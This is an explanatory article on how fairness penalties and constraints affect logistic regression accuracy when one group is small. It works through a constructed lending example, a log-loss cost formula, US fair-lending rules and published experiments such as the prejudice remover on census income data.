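# Fairness penalties in logistic regression when one group is small: when and why accuracy falls

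## How logistic regression is trained, and where a fairness term enters

Logistic regression estimates the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a patient's kidneys will fail. It learns from past cases in which the answer is known. The model can treat two groups of people differently even if it isn't told who belongs to which group, because other facts about a person are often correlated with group membership. One remedy is to add a fairness penalty to the training objective. This penalty grows with the difference in how the model treats the groups, and is multiplied by a chosen weight. Adding it sometimes lowers accuracy a lot, sometimes a little and sometimes not at all. The reasons are hardest to see when one group makes up only a few percent of the data.

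### From features to a prediction

The model first computes a score, which is a weighted sum of the facts (features) that the data hold about a person:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Training can change only the weights w and the constant b. The sigmoid function then turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose a model predicts whether a student will pass an exam, with the score −2 + 0.5 × (hours of revision) − 1 × (earlier exams failed). A student with seven hours of revision and one earlier failure has a score of 0.5, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.62. This probability is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the model predicts a pass. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that this threshold produces the fewest errors if the probabilities are right and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

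To train the model, a computer searches for the weights that give the lowest average log loss. The log loss for one person is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model gives a student a 0.62 probability of passing, the loss is −ln 0.62, or 0.48, if the student passes and −ln 0.38, or 0.97, if the student fails. If the model gives a probability of 0.99 to the wrong outcome, the loss is 4.6. Log loss is therefore higher for more confident mistakes, whereas accuracy (the fraction of correct predictions) counts all mistakes equally.

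A small change in one person's score changes that person's loss at the rate q − y, where q is the predicted probability of a yes and y is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. This rate is always between −1 and 1, so when the objective averages the loss over n people, one person's score can change it at a rate of at most 1/n. A group with 5% of the people supplies 5% of the terms in that average. If the two groups need different weights, the fitted weights will mostly suit the other 95%.

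### Measuring the difference between groups

A label or prediction is "positive" if it is a yes and "negative" if it is a no, whether or not the yes is good news. The base rate of a group is the fraction of its members whose true label is positive. Demographic parity, the simplest fairness measure, holds when the model predicts positive for the same fraction of both groups, regardless of the true labels. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes demographic parity as a stronger version of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. Selection rates of 20% and 17% would satisfy that rule but violate demographic parity.

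In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro raised two objections to demographic parity. It permits a model to select qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each group. This can easily happen when one group has little training data. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups' base rates differ.

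Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead, which uses the true labels. The true positive rate is the fraction of truly positive people whom the model predicts positive, and the false positive rate is the fraction of truly negative people whom it predicts positive. Equalized odds holds when each rate is the same in both groups. A perfect predictor always satisfies it, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups. They also defined a weaker version, equal opportunity, which compares only the true positive rates. All of these measures only compare the groups' rates with each other, so a model can also meet them by making the better-off group worse off, which is called levelling down.

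How a model can meet fairness criteria depends on whether it can use group membership at prediction time. Hardt and colleagues kept the trained score unchanged and gave each group its own threshold, adding randomness where necessary. Many other methods, including that of Agarwal and colleagues, do not need group membership at prediction time. They produce a shared model that applies the same weights and threshold to everyone, so any change made for one group also affects members of the other group with similar features.

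### Constraints and penalties

There are two ways to bring a fairness measure into training. A fairness constraint sets a limit c:

minimise the average log loss, subject to (difference between groups) ≤ c

A fairness penalty puts the difference into the objective with a weight λ:

minimise the average log loss + λ × (difference between groups)

In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) trained logistic regression under a fairness constraint and noted that the constraint can be rewritten as a penalty. Suppose, for example, that the lowest loss a model can reach with a difference of g is (1 − g)², for g between 0 and 1. With no fairness term, the best choice is g = 1. Under the constraint g ≤ 0.4, it is g = 0.4. With a penalty of weight λ, the objective is (1 − g)² + λg, which is lowest at g = 1 − λ/2. A weight of 1.2 therefore also gives g = 0.4. In general, any limit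 c between 0 and 1 gives the same result as a weight of 2(1 − c).

The matching weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the rate at which the loss would fall if one relaxed the limit slightly. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Position* that if a convex constrained problem has such a multiplier, its solution also minimises the penalised objective with that multiplier as the weight. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Log loss is convex in the weights of a logistic regression, so the correspondence holds as long as the fairness term is convex too.

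Without convexity, a penalty can be a very poor substitute for a constraint. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with a limit on sin x. Any penalty weight below 1 gives x = π/2, the same answer as with no limit. Any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which keeps sin x well below the limit but greatly increases the objective. No weight gives the point in between that solves the constrained problem. As the weight increases, the solution stays the same until the weight passes 1, then jumps to the other end of the range. A sudden drop in an accuracy curve may have this cause.

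Even in convex problems, the weight is hard to choose. A limit of 0.05 on a difference in rates can be interpreted directly, but the effect of a weight of 0.05 depends on the scale of the rest of the objective. Replacing the average log loss with the sum over n people, for instance, divides the penalty's relative weight by n if λ stays the same. Ramirez and colleagues report a test in which finding a weight that met a model-size requirement took seven full training runs. The weight that corresponds to a given limit also depends on the data. The same λ can correspond to one limit when the smaller group is 40% of the data and a very different one when it is 4%, so an experiment that holds λ fixed while the group sizes change does not hold the fairness requirement fixed.

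### Why the penalty uses a surrogate

The fairness measures above are differences between counts of people over a threshold. If a small change in the weights moves nobody across the threshold, the measure stays the same, and if someone crosses, it jumps. Between jumps its slope is zero, which gives no direction for adjusting the weights. Training methods that follow slopes therefore can't use these counts, so researchers replace them with a surrogate, a smooth quantity that they hope will move along with them.

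The simplest surrogate is the difference between the two groups' average scores. It is convex, and the covariance that Zafar and colleagues limited is this difference multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the smaller group's share of the data. But the averages can match even when the model predicts positive at very different rates for the two groups. Suppose everyone in the majority scores 1, and the minority has four people who score −1, −1, −1 and 7. Both averages are 1, so the surrogate is zero. Yet with the threshold at a score of zero, the model predicts positive for the whole majority and only a quarter of the minority.

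Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, traced this kind of failure to people far from the decision boundary, like the one with a score of 7. In a small group, a few such people are enough to cause it. Comparing average probabilities instead of average scores helps, because the sigmoid caps each person's contribution at 1. In the four-person example, the difference in average probabilities is 0.28, while the true difference is 0.75. Multiplying all scores by 10 before applying the sigmoid raises the 0.28 to 0.75.

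*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) gives a bound for surrogates of this steeper kind. If every person's surrogate value lies within γ of either 0 or 1, and the surrogate difference is at most ε, then the true difference in positive rates on the training data is at most ε + γ. No such bound holds for average scores, which have no upper limit. However, the tighter surrogate is not convex, so there is no longer a guarantee that each limit has a matching penalty weight. For this reason, Khatti and colleagues prefer constraints. In their experiments, raising a penalty weight to reduce the difference further could hurt accuracy badly, while a constraint could achieve the same reduction with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

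### Small groups and rare positives

People often run together two kinds of imbalance. A data set can contain few members of one group, and it can contain few positive labels. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, treat them as separate ratios, and either can occur without the other. When both occur they multiply. Here are 10,000 people with a minority share of 5% and a base rate of 10% in both groups:

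| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Minority | 50 | 450 | 500 |

Although the data set has 10,000 people, the minority's true positive rate is calculated from only 50 of them, so each one accounts for two percentage points. If the researchers set aside a fifth of the data for testing, about ten of the 50 will be in the test set, and each will account for ten points.

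Brzezinski and colleagues tested how group and class imbalance affect fairness measurements. From US census data they drew sets of 1,100 people, varied either the share of women or the share of high earners (the positive class) from 1% to 99%, and trained six kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, on 50 random splits of each set. Differences in true positive rates became unstable when positives were rare. Varying the share of women had much less effect. They held one share at one half while varying the other, so the experiment does not cover a small group that also has few positives.

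The table also shows how a fairness term changes each person's weight. In the average log loss, each person has a weight of 1/10,000. In a difference between the two groups' positive rates, a minority member has a weight of 1/500 and a majority member has a weight of 1/9,500, so the minority member counts 19 times as much.

A third imbalance is a difference in base rates between the groups. In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) analyse how this difference and group size affect the best possible shared rule. When a cell of the table is small, training fits the decision boundary mainly to the other cells, and collecting more data in the same proportions does not fix this. They also show that changing the groups' shares moves the boundary only where minority and majority members with the same features have different chances of being positive.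 When those chances differ and some further conditions hold, the gap in true positive rates grows at least in proportion to how far the majority's share exceeds one half. If the chances are the same in both groups, a small minority share does not harm the best shared rule, though a linear score too simple to fit both groups may still favour the larger one.

### What accuracy can register

Overall accuracy is an average over the two groups, with their shares as weights:

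accuracy = (1 − p) × (majority accuracy) + p × (minority accuracy)

When the minority makes up 5% of the data (p = 0.05), one point of accuracy lost in the majority cancels 19 points gained in the minority. Suppose a penalty raises minority accuracy from 60% to 79% and lowers majority accuracy from 90% to 89%. Overall accuracy stays at 88.5%. Even if every prediction for the minority went from right to wrong, overall accuracy would drop by only five points, so any larger drop must involve worse predictions for the majority.

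Accuracy should also be compared with that of a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same prediction. Both groups then have the same positive rate, true positive rate and false positive rate, so the classifier satisfies demographic parity and, as Hardt and colleagues note, trivially satisfies equalized odds. Logistic regression becomes a constant classifier when every weight is set to zero and only the intercept b is kept. This reliably brings a fairness term to zero, but other ways of doing so usually reduce accuracy less.

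The accuracy of the best constant classifier is the share of the more common label. With 10% positives, that is 90%. If a fairness penalty lowers a model's accuracy from 92% to 90.5%, the 1.5-point loss is three quarters of what the model had gained over this baseline by using people's features. For models that output probabilities, *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) uses the same kind of baseline, a constant probability equal to the overall share of positives.

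Few experiments compare a fairness method with a constant classifier. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey, found that 254 of 308 experiments used the original model for comparison, while only four publications used a constant classifier. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) came close to making this comparison. It tested 17 methods against Fairea, a benchmark that replaces a growing share of a model's predictions with the more common label and records how accuracy and fairness change.

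Sometimes no classifier with equal true positive rates across groups is more accurate than one that predicts the same label for everyone. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one yes-or-no feature and two groups. In this population 65% of people are positive, so predicting positive for everyone is right 65% of the time. The most accurate rule is right 68.75% of the time, but it finds every positive person in one group and only 36% of those in the other. No rule with equal true positive rates does better than 65%, even if it can use group membership and random choice. The two groups are the same size, so a fairness constraint can remove all the accuracy gained from the features even when neither group is small.

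## A worked example: a lender whose applicants are 95% one group

This example is constructed, and its numbers are simple enough to check by hand. A lender uses logistic regression to predict who will repay a loan, and approves everyone whose predicted probability is above 0.5. The model has two features: x₁ is 1 for applicants with a long credit history, and x₂ is 1 for applicants with a stable income. In the majority, 60% of applicants have a long credit history, against 20% in the minority. Half of all applicants have a stable income, regardless of their group or credit history. The minority share is 5%. The chance of repaying depends on the two features in the same way in both groups:

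| Long history (x₁) | Stable income (x₂) | Chance of repaying | Score | Share of majority | Share of minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 30% | 10% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.35 | −0.62 | 20% | 40% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | −2.94 | 20% | 40% |

Logistic regression can match these four probabilities exactly, with weights of 3.56 on credit history and 2.33 on income, and a constant of −2.94. The resulting rule approves applicants with a long credit history and rejects the rest, so it approves 60% of the majority and 20% of the minority. Its accuracy is 80% in both groups, because 80% of applicants with a long history repay and 80% of those without one default.

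The groups still fare very differently. Of the applicants who would repay, the rule approves 86% in the majority but only 50% in the minority, because half of the minority's good borrowers lack a long credit history. (These figures assume an unlimited supply of applicants, so they leave out the sampling noise that a small group would add.)

### Requiring equal average scores

Credit history is the only feature that differs between the groups, so the majority's average score is higher by 0.4 × 3.56, or 1.43. Suppose the lender now trains a shared model that must give both groups the same average score. The difference is always 0.4 times the weight on credit history, so that weight must be zero.

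Training then refits the remaining weights. The weight on income falls to 1.25 because the model can no longer separate applicants with the same income by credit history. It predicts a 70% chance of repayment for applicants with a stable income and 40% for the others, so it approves only those with a stable income, who make up half of each group.

| | Majority, before | Majority, after | Minority, before | Minority, after |
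|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| True positive rate | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 80% | 71% | 80% | 47% |

Average log loss rises from 0.423 to 0.642, and accuracy falls by 15 points. A constant classifier that approves everyone would be right 54.8% of the time, so the constraint removes 15 of the 25 points that the features had added over that baseline.

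The result is mixed for the minority. Good borrowers in the minority now have a better chance of a loan than good borrowers in the majority. But more than half of the approved minority applicants default. The new model also rejects minority applicants with a long credit history but no stable income. The original model approved them, and 65% of them would repay.

A better surrogate would not help here. Any shared rule approves applicants with a long history at the same rate in both groups, and the same is true of applicants without one. Since the share of applicants with a long history differs between the groups, their overall approval rates can match only if the rule approves applicants with and without a long history at equal rates. The most accurate rule that meets this condition, even allowing nonlinear and random rules, is to approve people with a stable income, which gives 65% accuracy.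 That rule is equally accurate in both groups, so the minority share doesn't affect the result.

### Increasing the penalty gradually

A fairness penalty reaches the same end point in steps. Let the penalty be λ times the absolute difference in average scores. At a minority share of 5%, increasing λ has these effects:

| λ | Weight on credit history | Approved (majority / minority) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
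| 0 to 0.15 | 3.56 to 1.67 | 60% / 20% | 80% |
| 0.15 to 0.22 | 1.67 to 1.06 | 80% / 60% | 73.7% |
| 0.22 to 0.37 | 1.06 to 0 | 50% / 50% | 65% |
| above 0.37 | 0 | 50% / 50% | 65% |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.15 more than halves the difference in average scores between the groups and raises log loss from 0.423 to 0.473. No decisions change anywhere in this range, so accuracy and approval rates stay the same. Someone who tried only these weights would see no loss of accuracy, but also no increase in the number of minority applicants approved.

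When λ reaches 0.15, the scores of people with a stable income but no long history rise above zero, and the model starts approving them. At 0.22, the scores of people with a long history but no stable income fall below zero, and the model starts rejecting them. Approval rates are now equal, although the average scores still differ. Increasing λ further raises the log loss without changing any decisions.

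The jumps are this large because the example has only four types of applicant. With many features, applicants' scores are more spread out and the curve is smoother. It can still start flat if few applicants score close to the threshold.

### Letting the lender use group membership

Now suppose the lender may use a group-aware rule. The lender can equalise approval rates with the least loss of accuracy by leaving the majority's decisions unchanged and lowering the minority's threshold from 0.5 to, say, 0.3. The lender then also approves minority applicants who have a stable income but no long history, which raises the minority's approval rate from 20% to 60%.

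These newly approved applicants repay 35% of the time. Rejecting them was right 65% of the time, so each changed decision costs 0.3 correct predictions on average. They make up 40% of the minority, so overall accuracy falls by 0.3 × 0.4 × p, or 0.12p:

| Minority share (p) | Accuracy lost, shared model | Accuracy lost, group-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 points | 6 points |
| 20% | 15 points | 2.4 points |
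| 5% | 15 points | 0.6 points |
| 1% | 15 points | 0.12 points |

With 10,000 applicants, 5% of them in the minority, the group-aware rule changes 200 decisions and adds 60 errors, all in the minority. The shared model changes 5,000 decisions and adds 1,500 errors, 1,425 of them in the majority. So when the minority is small, demographic parity adds few errors if the lender can adjust the minority's decisions separately. A shared model still adds many, because it loses the use of credit history for all applicants, however few are in the minority.

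### A formula for the cost

An approximate formula gives the extra log loss for any logistic regression that must have equal average scores:

extra loss ≈ (d·θ*)² / (2 d·H⁻¹d)

θ* is the list of weights that training finds without the constraint, and d is the list of differences between the groups' average features, with a zero for the constant. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, so d·θ* is the difference between the groups' average scores. H is the curvature of the loss at θ*, a matrix that measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away in each direction.

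The derivation is short. At θ* the slope of the loss is zero, so a small change δ in the weights raises the loss by about ½ δ·Hδ. To make the average scores equal, the change must satisfy d·δ = −d·θ*. The cheapest change that does so, which one can find with a Lagrange multiplier, is

δ = −H⁻¹d × (d·θ*) / (d·H⁻¹d)

and putting this into ½ δ·Hδ gives the formula.

When only one feature differs between the groups, as in the lender example, the formula becomes w²/(2[H⁻¹]), where w is that feature's weight and [H⁻¹] is its diagonal entry in the inverse of H. *Multilingual Brain Surgeon* (2024) gives the same expression for Optimal Brain Surgeon, a 1993 method for shrinking neural networks that estimates how much the error will rise if one weight is set to zero. The two problems are mathematically the same because the constraint here also sets a weight to zero.

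The formula is only rough for large changes. For the lender it gives 0.12, while the true increase is 0.22. Each person contributes to the curvature in proportion to q(1 − q), where q is their predicted probability. This is 0.05 when q is 0.95 and 0.25 when q is 0.5, so the loss curves more steeply when the model is less confident. Removing credit history makes the model less confident, so the formula, which uses the curvature at the start, gives too low a value. Using the curvature at the end point gives 0.35, which is too high.

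The formula is more useful for showing what the increase in log loss depends on. No term in it is multiplied by the minority share, p. The entries of d are differences between the two groups' averages, which can be as large for a small minority as for a large one. The minority share affects only θ* and H, which approach their values for the majority alone as p approaches zero. The increase in log loss therefore approaches the increase from imposing the same constraint on the majority's own model. This limit is zero only if the majority's model already gives both groups the same average score. In the lender example, the exact increase is 0.217 when the groups are equal in size, 0.219 when the minority is 5% of applicants, and 0.217 again in the limit as p approaches zero.

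This holds for a constraint that requires exact equality. A penalty with a fixed weight can behave differently if it depends on the group's share p, as the covariance that Zafar and colleagues limited does through the factor p(1 − p). If the lender penalised the absolute covariance, the weight on credit history would reach zero at λ = 1.4 with equal groups, but only at λ = 7.7 with a minority of 5%. With λ fixed at 1.4, the penalty would have a much weaker effect on the data set with the 5% minority, and accuracy could appear to hold up for that reason alone.

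A group-aware rule raises the log loss much less because it makes the denominator, d·H⁻¹d, larger. Suppose the lender adds a third feature that is 1 for minority applicants and 0 for everyone else. Its average differs by 1 between the groups, but changing its weight affects only minority applicants' scores, so the curvature in that direction is proportional to p. As p falls, d·H⁻¹d therefore grows roughly like 1/p, and the increase in log loss shrinks roughly in proportion to p. A weight of 1.43 on this feature equalises the average scores with all other weights unchanged. At a minority share of 5%, it raises the log loss by less than 0.008, compared with 0.219 for the shared model. It also produces the same decisions as lowering the minority's threshold to 0.3.

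Many real data sets fall in between, with no feature for group membership but with proxies, which are features correlated with it. A proxy that has little to do with repayment also makes the denominator larger, because putting weight on it raises log loss only slightly. In the equation for δ, such a feature can receive a substantial weight even if its original weight was zero. The constraint then reduces accuracy less, but some applicants gain or lose a loan because of an irrelevant feature.

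### Why anyone would train a shared model

The usual reason for training a shared model with a fairness term, instead of setting a separate threshold for each group, is legal. US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of their group) from disparate impact (an unjustified adverse effect of a practice that looks neutral). *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1991 amendment to US employment law that forbids different cutoff scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even for affirmative action. That appears to rule out separate thresholds in hiring. A shared model seems to avoid this problem because group membership influences the weights during training, but the same formula then scores every applicant.

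Lending has a similar rule. Under *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's regulation on equal credit, creditors generally may not consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, but they may favour applicants aged 62 or older. A lower threshold could therefore be lawful for older applicants and unlawful for a racial minority.

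Federal pressure on lenders to reduce disparate impact has weakened. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a rule (*12 CFR Part 1002*) stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact. The rule also stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special-purpose credit programmes, previously an exception to the ban on considering these traits. It took effect on July 21, the date given in Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the changes in court on October 29.

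By contrast, New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers home lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026, arguing that the surest way for lenders to avoid liability is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Shared models are supposed to solve this dilemma.

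They may not solve it, because the current federal regulation still covers neutral criteria that serve as proxies for a protected characteristic, if a lender designs or applies them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. A lender that trains a shared model to close a racial gap is deliberately shifting weight towards features that favour one group, so the regulation arguably covers this.

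### The case against withholding group membership

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) makes the best-known argument against training with group data and then predicting without it. The paper first shows that when the difference in positive rates between groups is limited, the most accurate rule applies a separate threshold for each group to the best available estimate of each person's probability. It then proves that a shared model with the same positive rates can't be more accurate than this rule, and can be equally accurate only if it makes the same decisions.

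If each group's approval rate is fixed, the lender is most accurate when it approves the applicants in each group who are most likely to repay. The shared model approves half of each group, but it approves people with a 35% chance of repaying and rejects people in the same group with a 65% chance. A group-aware rule that also approved half of each group, but chose those most likely to repay, would be right 76.7% of the time instead of 65%.

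The theorem assumes that the lender knows the true probabilities, which Lipton and colleagues acknowledge can be hard to estimate from unbalanced or unrepresentative data. This is a problem when the minority is small, because the group-aware rule depends on good estimates for that group in particular. The theorem also covers only criteria based on positive rates, so it does not apply directly to equal opportunity.

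#### Hair length and hiring

Lipton and colleagues built a data set of 2,000 job candidates, half of them women, to show how a shared model can achieve parity through a proxy. Past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged about 11 years for men and about 5 for women. Women also had longer hair, which played no part in hiring. They trained a classifier on 70% of the data with the method of Zafar and colleagues and tested it on the rest.

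The classifier nearly equalised hiring rates by giving weight to hair length, with women's rate at 105% of men's. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost their place because of short hair, and several men with too little experience gained one because of long hair. The hiring model could keep using experience and offset it with hair length, as the denominator of the cost formula predicts. The lender example has no such proxy, so the constraint makes the model drop a useful feature.

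#### Graduate admissions

The second experiment used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large US university, with faculty reviewers' judgements as the labels. Men and women had almost the same admission rate, so the researchers added discrimination by changing the labels of 25% of the admitted women to rejections. They then trained one logistic regression with a fairness constraint, one without it, and one to predict gender from the other features.

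Gender was hard to predict. The third model had an AUC of 0.59, which means it would rank a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, the fairness constraint mostly moved people according to their predicted gender. It turned 43 applicants' admissions into rejections, including five women whose other features resembled the men's. Many of the applicants who gained a place were men whose features resembled the women's.

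The constraint also had little effect on the gap. Without it, women's predicted admission rate was 71.4% of men's, and the constraint raised this to at most 77.6%. Separate thresholds for men and women raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a further loss of less than one point of accuracy. Because gender was so hard to infer, the shared model could do little to favour women, whereas the separate thresholds used gender directly.

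*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) later criticised such a model for its effect on applicants' incentives. The model favours people in fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and disadvantages people in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. A woman applying to study machine learning would therefore be worse off, and the model could reinforce the imbalance it was supposed to correct.

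#### Five public data sets

Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public data sets. The table gives the ratio of the protected group's positive rate to the other group's, so 100% is demographic parity. The last column is the ratio that separate thresholds achieved at the same accuracy as the constrained model.

| Prediction | Ratio, no constraint | Ratio, shared model with constraint | Accuracy, before → after | Ratio, separate thresholds |
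|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 31% | 29% | 85% → 85% | 53% |
| Response to bank marketing | 82% | 102% | 89% → 89% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 88% | 85% | 82% → 74% | 100% |
| Employee leaves | 65% | 69% | 87% → 86% | 100% |
| Customer leaves | 49% | 84% | 80% → 79% | 100% |

The constraint worked well for bank marketing and fairly well for customers, and it lowered accuracy by one point or less. For income and employees it barely changed the ratio, so the small loss of accuracy there is not evidence that parity can be achieved with little loss.

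The worst result was on the credit card data, where accuracy fell by eight points and the ratio moved slightly further from parity. A constant classifier that predicted no default for anyone would have done better on both measures. It would have been right more than 77% of the time, because fewer than a quarter of the cardholders defaulted, and it would have satisfied parity exactly. Lipton and colleagues attribute the result to the method's approximations, which offer no guarantee about accuracy. This is a failure of one training method, and a different one might have avoided it.

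The smaller group makes up at least about a third of each of these data sets, so the experiments show the advantage of a group-aware rule but don't test how that advantage grows as p falls.

### How much the shared model loses depends on what it can infer

Later theoretical work supports the argument of Lipton and colleagues and makes it more precise. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) studies the best possible predictions under demographic parity when the model cannot use group membership, with error measured by squared error instead of log loss. The best prediction for a person depends on the expected outcome given their features and on an estimate of how strongly those features indicate one group or the other. The optimal model therefore relies on an estimate of group membership, even though it never receives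 that information directly. Divol and Gaucher also show that such a model does not generally keep people within a group in order of their expected outcomes.

Divol and Gaucher cite an exact formula for the lowest possible error of group-aware predictions under parity. With two groups, the extra error is p(1 − p) times a squared distance between the groups' distributions of expected outcomes, where p is the minority share. If those distributions stay the same, the extra error at a minority share of 5% is about a fifth of what it is with groups of equal size. Divol and Gaucher have no comparable explicit formula for the shared case.

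The estimate of group membership also shows why a small minority share does not protect a shared model. The estimate divides the probability that an applicant belongs to each group by that group's share of all applicants. In the lender example, the minority makes up 9.5% of applicants without a long credit history and 5% of all applicants, so the estimate uses a ratio of 1.9, even though few of the applicants without a long history belong to the minority.

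*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends this kind of result to more than two groups and to other criteria, including equalized odds. In each case, the best rule adjusts a person's threshold by a weighted sum of the probabilities that the person belongs to each group. If the rule can use group membership, those probabilities are 0 or 1. Otherwise, they must be estimated from the features, and the accuracy of the estimates determines how close the rule can get to the group-aware one.

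The estimate can be very good for face photographs. Lohaus and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on photographs of celebrities to predict attributes such as smiling, with a penalty on the difference in positive rates. They tried 12 penalty weights for each of 72 pairs of a predicted attribute and a protected one. They then tested how well a logistic regression could predict the protected attribute from the network's last layer. Its predictions tended to improve as the penalty weight rose in 71 of the 72 pairs, and the trend was statistically significant in 62 of those. For one pair, it predicted gender with 98% accuracy from the networks with the strongest penalties.

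Lohaus and colleagues also built a model that used gender explicitly, adding a multiple of a gender estimate to the ordinary score, much as the lender added 1.43 to minority applicants' scores. This model closely reproduced the decisions of the penalised networks. When they replaced each person's gender estimate with one typical of the other gender, up to 30% of decisions about who counted as attractive changed, while retraining a network from a different random start changed only about 7%. For predicting smiles, where the penalty had reduced the gap only a little, few decisions changed and the test was inconclusive.

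Because gender could be estimated so well, withholding the true value barely reduced accuracy. When the gap for the "attractive" label had to shrink by 80%, separate thresholds based on true gender were 77.2% accurate, and the model that inferred gender was 77.0% accurate. The ordinary penalty was less reliable. It reached an 80% reduction in only one of eight tasks, and very large penalty weights could make a network give nearly every input the same prediction.

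Lohaus and colleagues conclude that these networks probably commit disparate treatment, because US law can also cover treatment based on inferred race or sex. On this view, a shared model gains little legal protection when it can infer the group well and loses much of its accuracy when it can't. They argue for changing the law to explicitly permit fairness methods.

Withholding group membership from a classifier lowers accuracy more on some data sets than on others. *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification* (Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues, 2024) approximates three tabular data sets by dividing people into 256 types, then calculates the most accurate classifier possible with and without access to the group. This removes the effects of a poor surrogate or an unsuitable model. When group membership is available, most single fairness criteria reduce accuracy only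 slightly. When both accuracy and false positive rates must be equal across groups, withholding group membership lowers accuracy by a further 3% on US census income data and 10% on law school data.

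## The prejudice remover on census income data (2012)

The prejudice remover, one of the earliest fairness penalties for logistic regression, aims at demographic parity. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, tested it on US census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. Accuracy fell by one point at a low penalty weight and by eight at a high one, where the model did barely better than predicting a low income for everyone. The prejudice remover uses group membership at prediction, so its accuracy loss can't have the same cause as that of the lender's shared model, which had to give up a useful feature for all applicants.

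### How the penalty works

The penalty is the mutual information between the prediction and the group, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. It is zero only if the two are independent. For men and women, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Average the predicted probabilities of a high income within each group, and over everybody. Call a group's average q₁ and the overall average q.
2. For each group, compute q₁ ln(q₁/q) + (1 − q₁) ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q)), which is zero if the group's average equals the overall one and grows as they move apart.
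3. Average the two results, weighting each group by its share of the data.
4. Multiply by a weight, η, and add the product to the average log loss.

Suppose a third of the people are women, and the average probabilities are 0.30 for men and 0.11 for women. The overall average is 0.237 and the mutual information is 0.024. With η = 5 the penalty adds 0.12 to the average log loss, and with η = 30 it adds 0.73. A model that ignored every feature and gave everyone a probability of 0.237 would have a log loss of 0.55 and no penalty. At η = 30, a model that keeps a gap of this size therefore has a worse objective value than one that ignores every feature.

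The model has one set of weights for men and another for women, each with its own constant, and only the penalty links them. It can therefore narrow the gap with little loss of accuracy by raising the women's constant and lowering the men's. But the penalty is not convex, so training can get stuck in a local minimum, a point that no small change improves even though a better solution exists.

### Results on the census data

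The data set had 16,281 records with 13 features besides gender. About a third of the records described women. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women had a high income, so high-earning women made up less than 4% of the data, or about 600 people. Kamishima and colleagues split the records into five parts, tested on each part after training on the other four, and averaged the results.

A classifier that predicts a low income for everyone is correct about 76.3% of the time. The table shows how much each model improves on that. The last column is the mutual information between predicted and true labels, rescaled to range from 0 to 1.

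| Model | Accuracy | Points above constant classifier | Difference in positive rates | Information about income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.851 | 8.8 | 0.189 | 0.267 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 5 | 0.842 | 7.9 | 0.143 | 0.240 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 15 | 0.801 | 3.8 | 0.050 | 0.158 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 30 | 0.769 | 0.6 | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| Adjusted naive Bayes | 0.813 | 5.0 | −0.002 | 0.191 |

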